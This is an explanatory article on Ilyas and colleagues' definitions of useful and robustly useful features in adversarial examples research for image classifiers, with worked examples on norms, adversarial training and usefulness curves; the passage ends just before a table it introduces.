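# Useful and robustly useful features: definitions under bounded perturbation

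## What are features, perturbations and adversarial examples?

In machine learning, a feature is a number computed from an input, such as a score for how furry the animal in a photograph looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes whichever small change to each input weakens that correlation most. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the two definitions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to give the wrong answer. Researchers have known for more than a decade that deep neural networks are vulnerable to them. Defences have improved, but networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision", according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving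 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

### Inputs, labels and features

The definitions start from a classification problem with two classes. An input x is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each input has a correct label y, which is either +1 or −1, such as +1 for a cat and −1 for a truck. The pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution D, which determines how often each kind of picture appears with each label. Training and test sets are samples from D, and an average "over the data" means an expected value under D. Ilyas and colleagues use two classes for simplicity, but the framework extends easily to more.

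A feature f is any function that assigns a real number to each input. Examples include the furriness score, the brightness of a single pixel, and the output of one unit in the last hidden layer of a neural network. People don't have to be able to recognise or name what f measures. Ilyas and colleagues define features this broadly so that they can discuss patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human observer.

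The definition also requires f to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts almost any feature that varies into this form. Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The corresponding feature is f(x) = (brightness − 0.5) / 0.25, so a brightness of 0.75 gives a feature value of 1.

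Features are required to have mean zero and variance one. Usefulness is the average of y·f(x), so without a fixed variance, multiplying f by ten would make it ten times as useful without adding any information about the label. The mean-zero condition matters when one class is more common. If 90% of the labels are +1, a "feature" that equals 1 for every input has an average y·f(x) of 0.8, although it carries no information about any particular picture. The mean-zero condition excludes it. Both conditions apply to the data before an adversary changes them, so a feature's values on perturbed inputs need not have mean zero or variance one.

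A classifier in this framework consists of a set of features F, a weight w_f for each of them and a constant b, the bias. It predicts

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ),

where the sum runs over the features in F. The prediction is +1 when the total is positive and −1 when it is negative. Take two features with weights 0.5 and 1, and no bias. An input with feature values 1.2 and −0.4 gets a total of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the prediction is +1. A deep network fits the same description if one treats the units of its last hidden layer as the features, since the only step after that layer is a linear classifier. All the complexity of the network then sits inside the functions f.

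### Adversarial examples

The total is only 0.2, so moving the second feature from −0.4 to −0.7 lowers the total to −0.1 and changes the prediction to −1. An adversary could cause this if they can move the feature that far with a change to the picture that a person would not notice.

A small change to an input can usually make an ordinary neural network misclassify it. Mądry and Kolter, in their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a model classifies as a pig with 91% confidence. When they add a certain noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the image still looks like the same pig, but the model classifies it as an airliner with 99% confidence. An attacker finds such a pattern by keeping the model's parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it. *Adversarial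 Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), points out that random noise seldom has this effect.

An adversarial example for an input x with label y is an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where δ belongs to an agreed perturbation set Δ. Most work takes Δ to be all changes whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation radius. This limit is a rough stand-in for the judgement that the change should not affect the right answer. For example, rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values but leaves the subject obvious. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) mentions rotations and translations as alternative perturbations and treats the right choice of Δ as a question for each domain.

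Standard accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly without perturbation, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nobody can check every perturbation of an image, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. The published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

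### Norms and the dual norm

A norm assigns a length to a list of numbers. Schmidt (2014), in *CPSC 540 Notes on Norms*, gives the three that matter here. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. For the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04), these norms are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively.

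An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the adversary can change all of them at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the adversary can spread thinly over the picture or concentrate in one place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of published robust models, uses the customary radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Image files usually record each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps on that scale, or about 3% of the full range.

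A perturbation can meet either of the two CIFAR-10 limits and still exceed the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. A claim that a feature or a model is robust therefore has a definite meaning only when the norm and radius are specified.

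The dual norm measures how far an adversary can shift a weighted sum of the entries of x. If w is the list of weights, the sum is w·x, and a perturbation δ changes it to w·x + w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of length at most 1, so a radius of ε allows a shift of up to ε times the dual norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm because, as El Ghaoui explains in *Dual Norm*, the best perturbation moves every entry by the full allowance, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative.

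Let w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary picks δ = (0.1, −0.1) and raises the sum by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along w. It is (0.06, −0.08), and it raises the sum by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which is 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm of w. To lower the sum, the adversary reverses the signs of δ. Goh (2019) uses the same quantity in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* to calculate how much of a linear feature's usefulness an adversary can remove.

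These shifts are modest when x has two entries but large when it has thousands. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to give an early explanation of adversarial examples. If x has n entries and the average size of a weight is m, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the sum by ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n although no single entry moves by more than ε. For 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the original images and on 99% of the images perturbed at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the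 digits easily.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on the training data, which is an estimate of the expected loss E[ L(x, y; θ) ] under D. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is minus the average of y times the classifier's weighted sum. Any feature that correlates with the label can lower this loss, even if an adversary could easily reverse the correlation. As Mądry and Kolter write, "in standard training, all correlation is good correlation". Since the objective doesn't include an adversary, there is little reason to expect standard training to produce a robust classifier.

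Adversarial training changes the objective to the worst case within the perturbation set:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out this form for deep networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, drawing on a much older literature on robust optimisation. For each batch of inputs, the training procedure searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most under the current parameters, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs with their original labels.

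For a linear model, we can compute the worst perturbation exactly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that this perturbation adds ε times the dual norm of the weights to the absolute error on each example, before squaring. With weights (3, −4), an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and an original error of 0.2, the squared error rises from 0.04 to (0.2 + 0.1 × 7)² = 0.81. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, measuring their size with the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation.

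This shortcut does not work for deep networks, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues approximated the worst case with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that each raise the loss and corrects any step that leaves the permitted region. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against this attack in 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, which run to 2024, has 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 93.6% standard accuracy.

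Bunzel found that, at the same radius, the standard accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. About half of those comparisons use a similar architecture rather than an exact match, but the average gap is nearly the same, 7.9 points, for exact matches alone.

### Where the definitions came from

The distinction between robust and non-robust features came from an attempt to explain this loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had observed that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when training data were scarce but lowered it when data were plentiful. They built a toy model in which one feature usually agrees with the label and withstands small perturbations, while many others correlate only weakly with the label and are easy to reverse. A classifier must combine the weak features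 to reach near-perfect accuracy, but doing so leaves it with no defence against the adversary. They used "robust" and "non-robust" only to name the coordinates of this artificial distribution.

A year later Ilyas and five colleagues, a group that included four people who had worked on the toy model, turned the contrast into general definitions. To make a claim about real data, they replaced coordinates with arbitrary functions of the input and allowed any data distribution. They argued that many adversarial examples arise because the model has learned something true. Some patterns in the data predict the label on both training images and new ones, but a small perturbation can reverse them, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them. Much earlier work had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance fluctuations in the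 training set. Two networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns, which would explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another.

On this view, vulnerability is partly a property of the data set. It also depends on a human choice, because people decide which perturbations should not matter. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might have other causes too, and cited the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful non-robust features. The field has not since settled on their explanation. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues list it as one of several proposals and add a geometric one, in which the images that a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to some of them.

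## What exactly do "useful" and "robustly useful" mean?

Ilyas and colleagues sort features by two averages over the data, one computed without an adversary and one with. Both averages are related to accuracy, but neither measures it. Later restatements have loosened the three original definitions in a few places where the exact wording matters.

### The three definitions

A feature f is *ρ-useful*, for a number ρ above 0, if

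E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

E is again the average over the data, so the condition is that the label times the feature value, y·f(x), is at least ρ on average. This product is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label and negative when it has the opposite sign. A feature that satisfies the condition for ρ = 0.3 also satisfies it for ρ = 0.2, so Ilyas and colleagues write ρ_D(f) for the largest ρ that works. This is the feature's usefulness, and it equals the average of y·f(x).

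A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for a number γ above 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

For each input, the formula takes the lowest value of the label times the feature that any permitted perturbation can produce, and it requires these lowest values to average at least gamma. Here inf stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever some perturbation reaches it. The perturbation set Δ(x) can differ between inputs, for instance to keep every pixel value in its valid range. The average on the left side of the inequality is the feature's robust usefulness.

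The infimum is inside the average, so the adversary sees each input and its label before choosing a perturbation for that input. An adversary limited to one perturbation for all inputs would be weaker. The label y is still that of the original input.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ "bounded away from zero", but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. In terms of the two averages, its usefulness is clearly above 0 and its robust usefulness is below 0.

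The table below shows a feature on four pictures, which are enough to cover all the cases. The feature has mean zero, variance one and usefulness 0.6. The last three columns give the lowest values of y·f(x+δ) for three adversaries, who can lower the product by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on every picture.

| Picture | y | f(x) | y·f(x) | Lowered by 0.5 | Lowered by 0.6 | Lowered by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
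| 1 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The feature is robustly useful against the weakest adversary, with γ = 0.1. It is a useful non-robust feature against the strongest adversary, and neither against the middle one.

### Signs, zeros and scaling

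A feature that correlates negatively with the label is as informative as one that correlates positively. If f has an average y·f(x) of −0.4, then −f has a usefulness of 0.4. Negating the robust average of f does not give the robust average of −f, because the adversary against −f tries to raise y·f rather than lower it. One must therefore fix the sign before computing the robust average.

A feature whose robust usefulness is exactly 0 is neither robust nor non-robust, because the two definitions use slightly different conditions. A robust feature must satisfy the inequality for some γ strictly above 0, while a useful non-robust feature must fail it for every γ ≥ 0. A robust usefulness of 0 satisfies the inequality at γ = 0 but at no positive γ, so it meets neither condition. Measured averages are almost never exactly 0, but this case can describe an adversary that removes a feature's information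 without reversing it. For example, an adversary might be able to erase a faint mark that identifies the class but not draw the mark of the other class. It could then bring the feature to 0 on every input but could not flip its sign.

Restatements differ on this point. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) keep the original wording. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) count everything that is useful but not robust as non-robust, so every useful feature falls into one category or the other. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) is stricter. It requires a perturbed feature to correlate with a different class to count as non-robust, so the erased mark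 would not qualify.

Some versions change more than the boundary. *Adversarial Training for EM Classification Networks* (2020) requires a feature to correlate with the true labels of all the inputs within the adversary's reach, whereas the original definition uses only the label of the unperturbed input. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds an artificial data set in which robust features have high amplitude and non-robust features have low amplitude, and describes this as an approximation. Amplitude and robustness are related, since scaling a low-amplitude feature up to variance one also scales up the effect of any perturbation on it, but amplitude is not part of the definition. Other recent work, such as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), keeps both ρ and γ and applies the definitions to any number of classes.

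The phrase "bounded away from zero" adds a requirement only for a family of features, since any single positive number is some distance from zero. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature has a usefulness of about 0.04, which tends to zero as d grows and so fails the condition. The average of all d features, scaled to variance 1, meets the condition because its usefulness stays at 0.97 as d grows.

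Because f has mean zero, its usefulness, the average of y·f(x), is the covariance between the feature and the label. When the two classes are equally common, the label also has variance one, so usefulness is the correlation coefficient and lies between −1 and 1. With unequal classes, the maximum is lower. For example, if 90% of the labels are +1, the label has a standard deviation of 0.6, so no feature can have a usefulness above 0.6.

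Robust usefulness has the same upper bound as usefulness but no lower bound, because the scaling uses only unperturbed data. For example, a pixel whose brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.01 over the data set, on a scale from 0 to 1, might have a usefulness of 0.3. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the adversary move this feature by 3.1 standard deviations, so its robust usefulness would be about −2.8. How fast robust usefulness falls as the radius grows depends on the feature, and one can calculate it exactly for a linear feature.

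### From usefulness to accuracy

For a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1, usefulness is accuracy on another scale. The product y·f(x) is 1 when the feature matches the label and −1 when it does not. With an error rate of e, the average is (1 − e) − e, so

usefulness = 1 − 2 × error.

*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) uses the same identity in the form ½(1 − y·f(x)), which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mean-zero condition restricts the identity to features that output +1 for exactly half of the inputs. A rule that outputs +1 for 60% of them has to be shifted and rescaled, which makes its values about 0.82 and −1.22.

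With an adversary, the lowest value of y·f(x+δ) is −1 if any permitted perturbation makes the feature wrong, and 1 otherwise. Therefore

robust usefulness = 1 − 2 × robust error.

Such a feature is robust if its robust accuracy is above 50%. It is a useful non-robust feature if it is accurate on clean data but its robust accuracy is below 50%. For example, a feature with 5% error and 60% robust error has a usefulness of 0.9 and a robust usefulness of −0.2, so it counts as non-robust even though it is still right on 40% of inputs under the worst perturbation.

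If a feature can take many values, its usefulness sets only a lower bound on the accuracy of its sign. Let Z = y·f(x), which has mean ρ. Since y² is always 1 and f has mean zero and variance one, the mean square of Z is 1 and its variance is 1 − ρ². The sign of f fails to match the label when Z ≤ 0, which means Z is at least ρ below its mean.

Cantelli's inequality limits how often this can happen. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Wu, Masegosa and colleagues, 2021) states the inequality as a bound of V / (t² + V) on the probability that a quantity with variance V exceeds its mean by t or more. Setting V = 1 − ρ² and t = ρ makes the denominator 1, so the probability is at most 1 − ρ². The sign of a feature with usefulness ρ is therefore right at least ρ² of the time.

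There is also a direct proof. (1 − ρZ)² is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Z ≤ 0, so its average is at least the share of inputs with Z ≤ 0. That average equals 1 − 2ρ·ρ + ρ²·1 = 1 − ρ², so the share is at most 1 − ρ². Wu and colleagues prove the general inequality in the same way, by measuring squared distance from a freely chosen reference point and then picking the point that gives the tightest bound, which here is 1/ρ.

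The table compares this minimum with the accuracy of two common kinds of feature when both classes are equally likely. The last column assumes that f is normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in both.

| Usefulness ρ | Guaranteed accuracy, ρ² | Feature with values ±1 | Normally distributed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 85% | 84% |
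| 0.9 | 81% | 95% | 98% |

The guarantee is better than a coin flip only when ρ is above about 0.71, and no stronger guarantee is possible from ρ alone. Germain and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for weighted votes, where the error is at most 1 minus the ratio of the margin's squared mean to its mean square, and they describe a distribution that attains it. For a single feature, that distribution makes Z equal to 0 on a share 1 − ρ² of the inputs and 1/ρ on the rest. Z then has mean ρ and mean square 1, as required, and its sign is right on exactly ρ² of the inputs.

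The robust version replaces Z by its worst-case value, m = inf y·f(x+δ). If m is above 0, the sign of f is right under every permitted perturbation. The same argument shows that, for a feature with robust usefulness γ above 0, this happens at least

γ² / E[m²]

of the time. The denominator stays in the formula because nothing fixes the mean square of m at 1. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the adversary can lower Z by 0.2 on every input. Then γ is 0.3, the mean square of m is 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.84, and the guaranteed robust accuracy is 0.09 / 0.84, or about 11%. Without the adversary, it was 25%.

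### A useful feature that is nearly always wrong

The gap between usefulness and accuracy can be extreme. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that, in each, y·f equals 9 on 1% of the inputs and −0.05 on the other 99%. This could happen in a photo collection where a few pictures carry a coloured stamp that identifies the class, while a faint tint in all the others points slightly towards the wrong class.

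The average of y·f is 0.09 − 0.0495 = 0.0405. The mean square is about 0.81, and dividing f by its square root, 0.90, gives the feature variance one. After scaling, y·f is 9.98 on the stamped pictures and −0.055 on the rest, and the usefulness is about 0.045. The feature is therefore ρ-useful, even though its sign is right for only 1% of the pictures. The reversed feature, −f, has the right sign for 99% of them but a usefulness of −0.045. Applying the rule that one should reverse a negatively correlated feature would turn −f back into f and reduce the share of correct signs from 99% to 1%.

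Ilyas and colleagues remark that a linear classifier trained on ρ-useful features can generalise non-trivially. When the classes are equally common, this is true of what such a classifier can do. Usefulness is then half the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. If the average is higher in class +1, f must exceed some threshold more often in class +1 than in class −1, so predicting +1 above that threshold and −1 otherwise is right more than half of the time. With the stamped photographs, a threshold of 1 gives 50.5% accuracy, while a negative weight on f gives 99%.

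Ordinary training finds neither solution. With the logistic loss, or any other smooth convex loss that falls as the label times the classifier's output rises, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight, at a weight of zero, is the usefulness times a negative constant. Increasing the weight from zero therefore lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a positive weight. The two classes mirror each other, so the best bias is zero. The trained classifier follows the sign of f and gets 99% of the pictures wrong, both in the training set and on new data. The same data contain a highly useful feature, the negative of the sign of f, with a usefulness of 0.98, and a classifier that could also use it would do well. The remark thus needs an assumption about how the feature's values are distributed, such as the ±1 values or normal distributions in the table above.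 *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) avoids the problem by measuring usefulness as accuracy above that of always guessing the more common label.

Robust usefulness is also an average, so a few inputs can largely determine whether it is high or low. If the photographs are far enough apart, f can keep the same value on every perturbed version of each one. The robust usefulness of f is then also 0.045, so f is a robust feature even though its robust accuracy is 1%.

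In the opposite case, a feature equals the label on every unperturbed input, so its usefulness is 1. On 99% of the inputs, the adversary can lower y·f only to 0.4, but on the remaining 1% the feature is so steep that the adversary can lower it to −50. The robust usefulness is 0.396 − 0.5, or about −0.1. The feature is therefore useful and non-robust by definition, although no permitted perturbation changes its sign on 99% of the inputs. Knowing whether a feature is robust is thus not enough to tell whether a perturbation can change its sign on a particular image.

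### What the two loss functions reward

Multiplied out, the correlation loss (minus the average of y times the classifier's total) is

−b · E[y] − Σ w_f · ρ_f,

where ρ_f is the usefulness of feature f. Raising the weight of a feature by a small amount lowers the loss by ρ_f times that amount. No other property of the feature enters the formula. Two features with a usefulness of 0.3 are interchangeable, even if one has a robust usefulness of 0.2 and the other −0.5.

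Without a limit on the weights, the loss has no minimum, because doubling all the weights doubles the gain. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) study the same loss with a constant added, and they limit the size of the weights. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weight for each feature is ρ_f/λ, so the classifier weights its features in proportion to their usefulness. They also point out that large gains on some inputs can make up for confident mistakes on others. This happens with the stamped photographs.

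The correlation loss is less artificial than it looks. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, when the penalty on the weights is strong enough, a wide class of smooth convex losses gives nearly the same classifier as the correlation loss, up to scale. Ilyas and colleagues claim that a classifier will use any useful feature it has, but this can fail when the penalty is weak, because under most losses a feature's weight also depends on its overlap with other features. Suppose f₁ has usefulness 0.6, f₂ has usefulness 0.3, and their correlation is 0.5. Under the correlation loss, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Under the squared loss, the best weights are 0.6 and 0, since f₂ adds nothing to a linear prediction that already includes f₁.

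The adversarial loss instead averages the worst case for each input. For a classifier with one feature, a weight w of 0 or more and no bias, it equals −w times the feature's robust usefulness. If a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and a robust usefulness of −0.5, each unit of positive weight lowers the standard loss by 0.3 but raises the adversarial loss by 0.5. A negative weight also raises the adversarial loss, by at least 0.3 per unit of magnitude, because the adversary then raises y·f. The best weight is therefore zero. With the same penalty as before, a robust feature gets the weight γ/λ, where γ is now its robust usefulness. A feature with a robust usefulness of exactly 0 leaves the adversarial loss unchanged at any positive weight, which is consistent with its belonging to neither category.

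When a model combines several features, the same perturbation affects all of them, and it may not be the worst one for each. The adversarial loss can then be lower than if each feature were perturbed separately, so adding a non-robust feature may still improve the combination.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the standard loss and minimising the adversarial loss can give classifiers with very different accuracy in their toy model, where the one strong feature equals the label with probability p. They consider a linear classifier with weights of length 1 and the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the product of the label and the weighted sum of the features, or 0 if that is negative. For p up to 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d, minimising the standard loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ radius of 2η or more. Minimising the adversarial loss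 gives standard and robust accuracy both equal to p at any radius below 1. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 94 points.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives an exact solution for a related model, in which the inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the adversary has an ℓ∞ radius of ε. The linear classifier with the best robust accuracy weights each coordinate by its mean after moving that mean towards zero by ε, and gives no weight to a coordinate whose mean is within ε of zero. For means of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Each weight equals the coordinate's robust usefulness before scaling, with negative values replaced by zero.

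Tsipras and colleagues found a similar cut-off in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features below a certain level of correlation. Standard training alone could also produce a robust classifier if they kept only the features that correlated relatively well with the label. Adding the weaker features back raised standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

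## How does a feature's usefulness fall as the allowed perturbation grows?

The *usefulness curve* R(ε) plots a feature's robust usefulness against the perturbation radius ε. It starts at the feature's ordinary usefulness, R(0) = ρ, because an adversary with a radius of zero cannot change the input. It never rises, because an adversary with a larger radius can still choose any of the smaller perturbations. The *critical radius* is where the curve reaches zero or jumps below it. The feature is robust below this radius, and it is a useful non-robust feature once the curve is negative.

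### Robust at one radius, non-robust at another

Nearly every useful feature is robust at some radii and non-robust at others, so calling a feature robust or non-robust makes sense only for a given radius. If f is continuous, a tiny perturbation changes its value only a little, so R(ε) stays close to ρ when ε is small enough. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 1 lets the adversary turn any picture into any other. Since f has mean zero and variance one, it is negative for some pictures and positive for others. The adversary can therefore give every picture of class +1 a negative value and every picture of class −1 a positive value, which makes R(ε) negative.

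The data also limit how large a critical radius can be. If a cat picture and a truck picture are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can turn both into the picture z halfway between them. The product y·f is then f(z) for the cat and −f(z) for the truck, so the two worst-case values add up to zero or less for any f. If one can pair every input of class +1 with an input of class −1 in this way, and the classes are equally common, no feature is robust at radius ε.

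Such pairs are rare at the radii researchers normally use. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distances between images of different classes in samples of 10,000. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. Half of each distance (0.135 and 0.035) is more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), so no pair of images in either sample forces a feature to fail at that radius.

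### Linear features

For a linear feature, Goh calculates the whole curve. Suppose that each entry of x has mean zero, and let a be a list of weights. Dividing the weighted sum a·x by its standard deviation σ gives the feature f(x) = a·x / σ. The adversary can shift a·x by up to ε‖a‖\* in either direction, where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of a, and can therefore lower y·f(x) by ε‖a‖\*/σ, whichever label the input has. This amount is the same for every input, so

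R(ε) = ρ − ε · ‖a‖\* / σ.

A feature's usefulness falls linearly as the allowed perturbation ε grows, reaching zero at the critical radius ρσ / ‖a‖\*. For example, let a = (3, −4), σ = 2 and ρ = 0.7. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is 7, so usefulness is 0.7 − 3.5ε and the critical radius is 0.2. For an ℓ2 adversary, the dual norm is 5, so usefulness is 0.7 − 2.5ε and the critical radius is 0.28. If pixel values must also stay within their valid range, the adversary has fewer perturbations to choose from, so the true usefulness is at least as high as the linear formula gives.

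The critical radius of a linear feature is the average distance of the inputs from the plane where a·x = 0, with a minus sign for inputs on the wrong side. Since ρσ is the average of y·(a·x), the critical radius equals that average divided by ‖a‖\*, and Risse and colleagues prove that the distance from an input to the plane is |a·x| / ‖a‖\*. For a single input on the right side, this distance is the largest perturbation that a linear classifier is sure to withstand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a normalised margin.

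With an ℓ2 adversary and weights of length 1, the slope is −1/σ, so features are least robust along the directions in which the data vary least. Goh took the main directions in which the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10 vary as features, and plotted the usefulness and robustness of each. Directions that correspond to fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others. No direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined directions to construct features that were.

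### Features that are not linear

Near any one input, a differentiable feature is almost linear, with its gradient ∇f(x) in place of a/σ. A small perturbation can therefore lower y·f(x) by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Averaging over the data gives the initial slope of the curve:

R′(0) = −E[ ‖∇f(x)‖\* ],

provided that there is a limit to how steep f can be. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the corresponding result for a classifier's loss, which a small attack raises by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient.

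The initial slope may not predict the rest of the curve. For example, a feature might be close to +1 on one class and −1 on the other, with a fine ripple of height 0.1 added. The steep sides of the ripple make the initial slope large. But once the adversary has moved an input to the nearest trough, or to the nearest crest if the label is −1, it can't use the ripple to reduce usefulness any further. The curve therefore drops quickly from about 1 to about 0.9 and stays there until the adversary can reach the other class.

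The Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee at every radius. This is the smallest number L such that the values of f at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. No perturbation within the radius can lower y·f(x) by more than Lε, so

R(ε) ≥ ρ − Lε,

and the critical radius is at least ρ/L. For a linear feature, L equals ‖a‖\*/σ and the guarantee is exact. For other features it may be very cautious, because L depends only on the steepest place. If the ripple has a maximum steepness of 100, the guaranteed critical radius is about 0.01, even if the true one is many times larger.

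Neither result helps with a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1, since its gradient is zero except where it jumps. Since its robust usefulness is 1 minus twice its robust error, the curve is

R(ε) = 1 − 2 × (share of inputs within ε of a mistake),

where an input that is already wrong has a distance of 0. The curve records how far the inputs lie from the nearest mistake, and it crosses zero at the median of these distances. A few inputs with very large distances can raise the critical radius of a linear feature, which is a mean, but have no such effect on a median.

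### A strong feature and many weak ones

The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues contains two features with very different usefulness curves. The first is the strong coordinate x₁, which equals the label y with probability p. The second is the average of the d weak coordinates, each with mean η·y and variance 1. Let d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, and let the adversary have an ℓ∞ radius of ε.

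The sign of x₁ has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Because x₁ is always +1 or −1, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its sign, so its usefulness under perturbation stays at 0.9 for all radii below 1, then drops to −1.

The average of the weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03·y and, within each class, a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its standard deviation over all the data is √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.0316. The weights are 1/10,000 each, so their ℓ1 norm, which is the dual norm here, is 1. Goh's formula gives

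R(ε) = (0.03 − ε) / 0.0316.

The averaged feature's usefulness is 0.949 without an adversary, zero at ε = 0.03 and −0.949 at ε = 0.06. A single weak coordinate has a usefulness of about 0.03 − ε. Averaging multiplies both the starting value and the slope by about 32, so the critical radius, where usefulness reaches zero, stays the same.

The table shows results for two features, the weak average and its sign, as the radius grows. For comparison, the sign of x₁ has a robust usefulness of 0.9 and a robust accuracy of 95% in every row.

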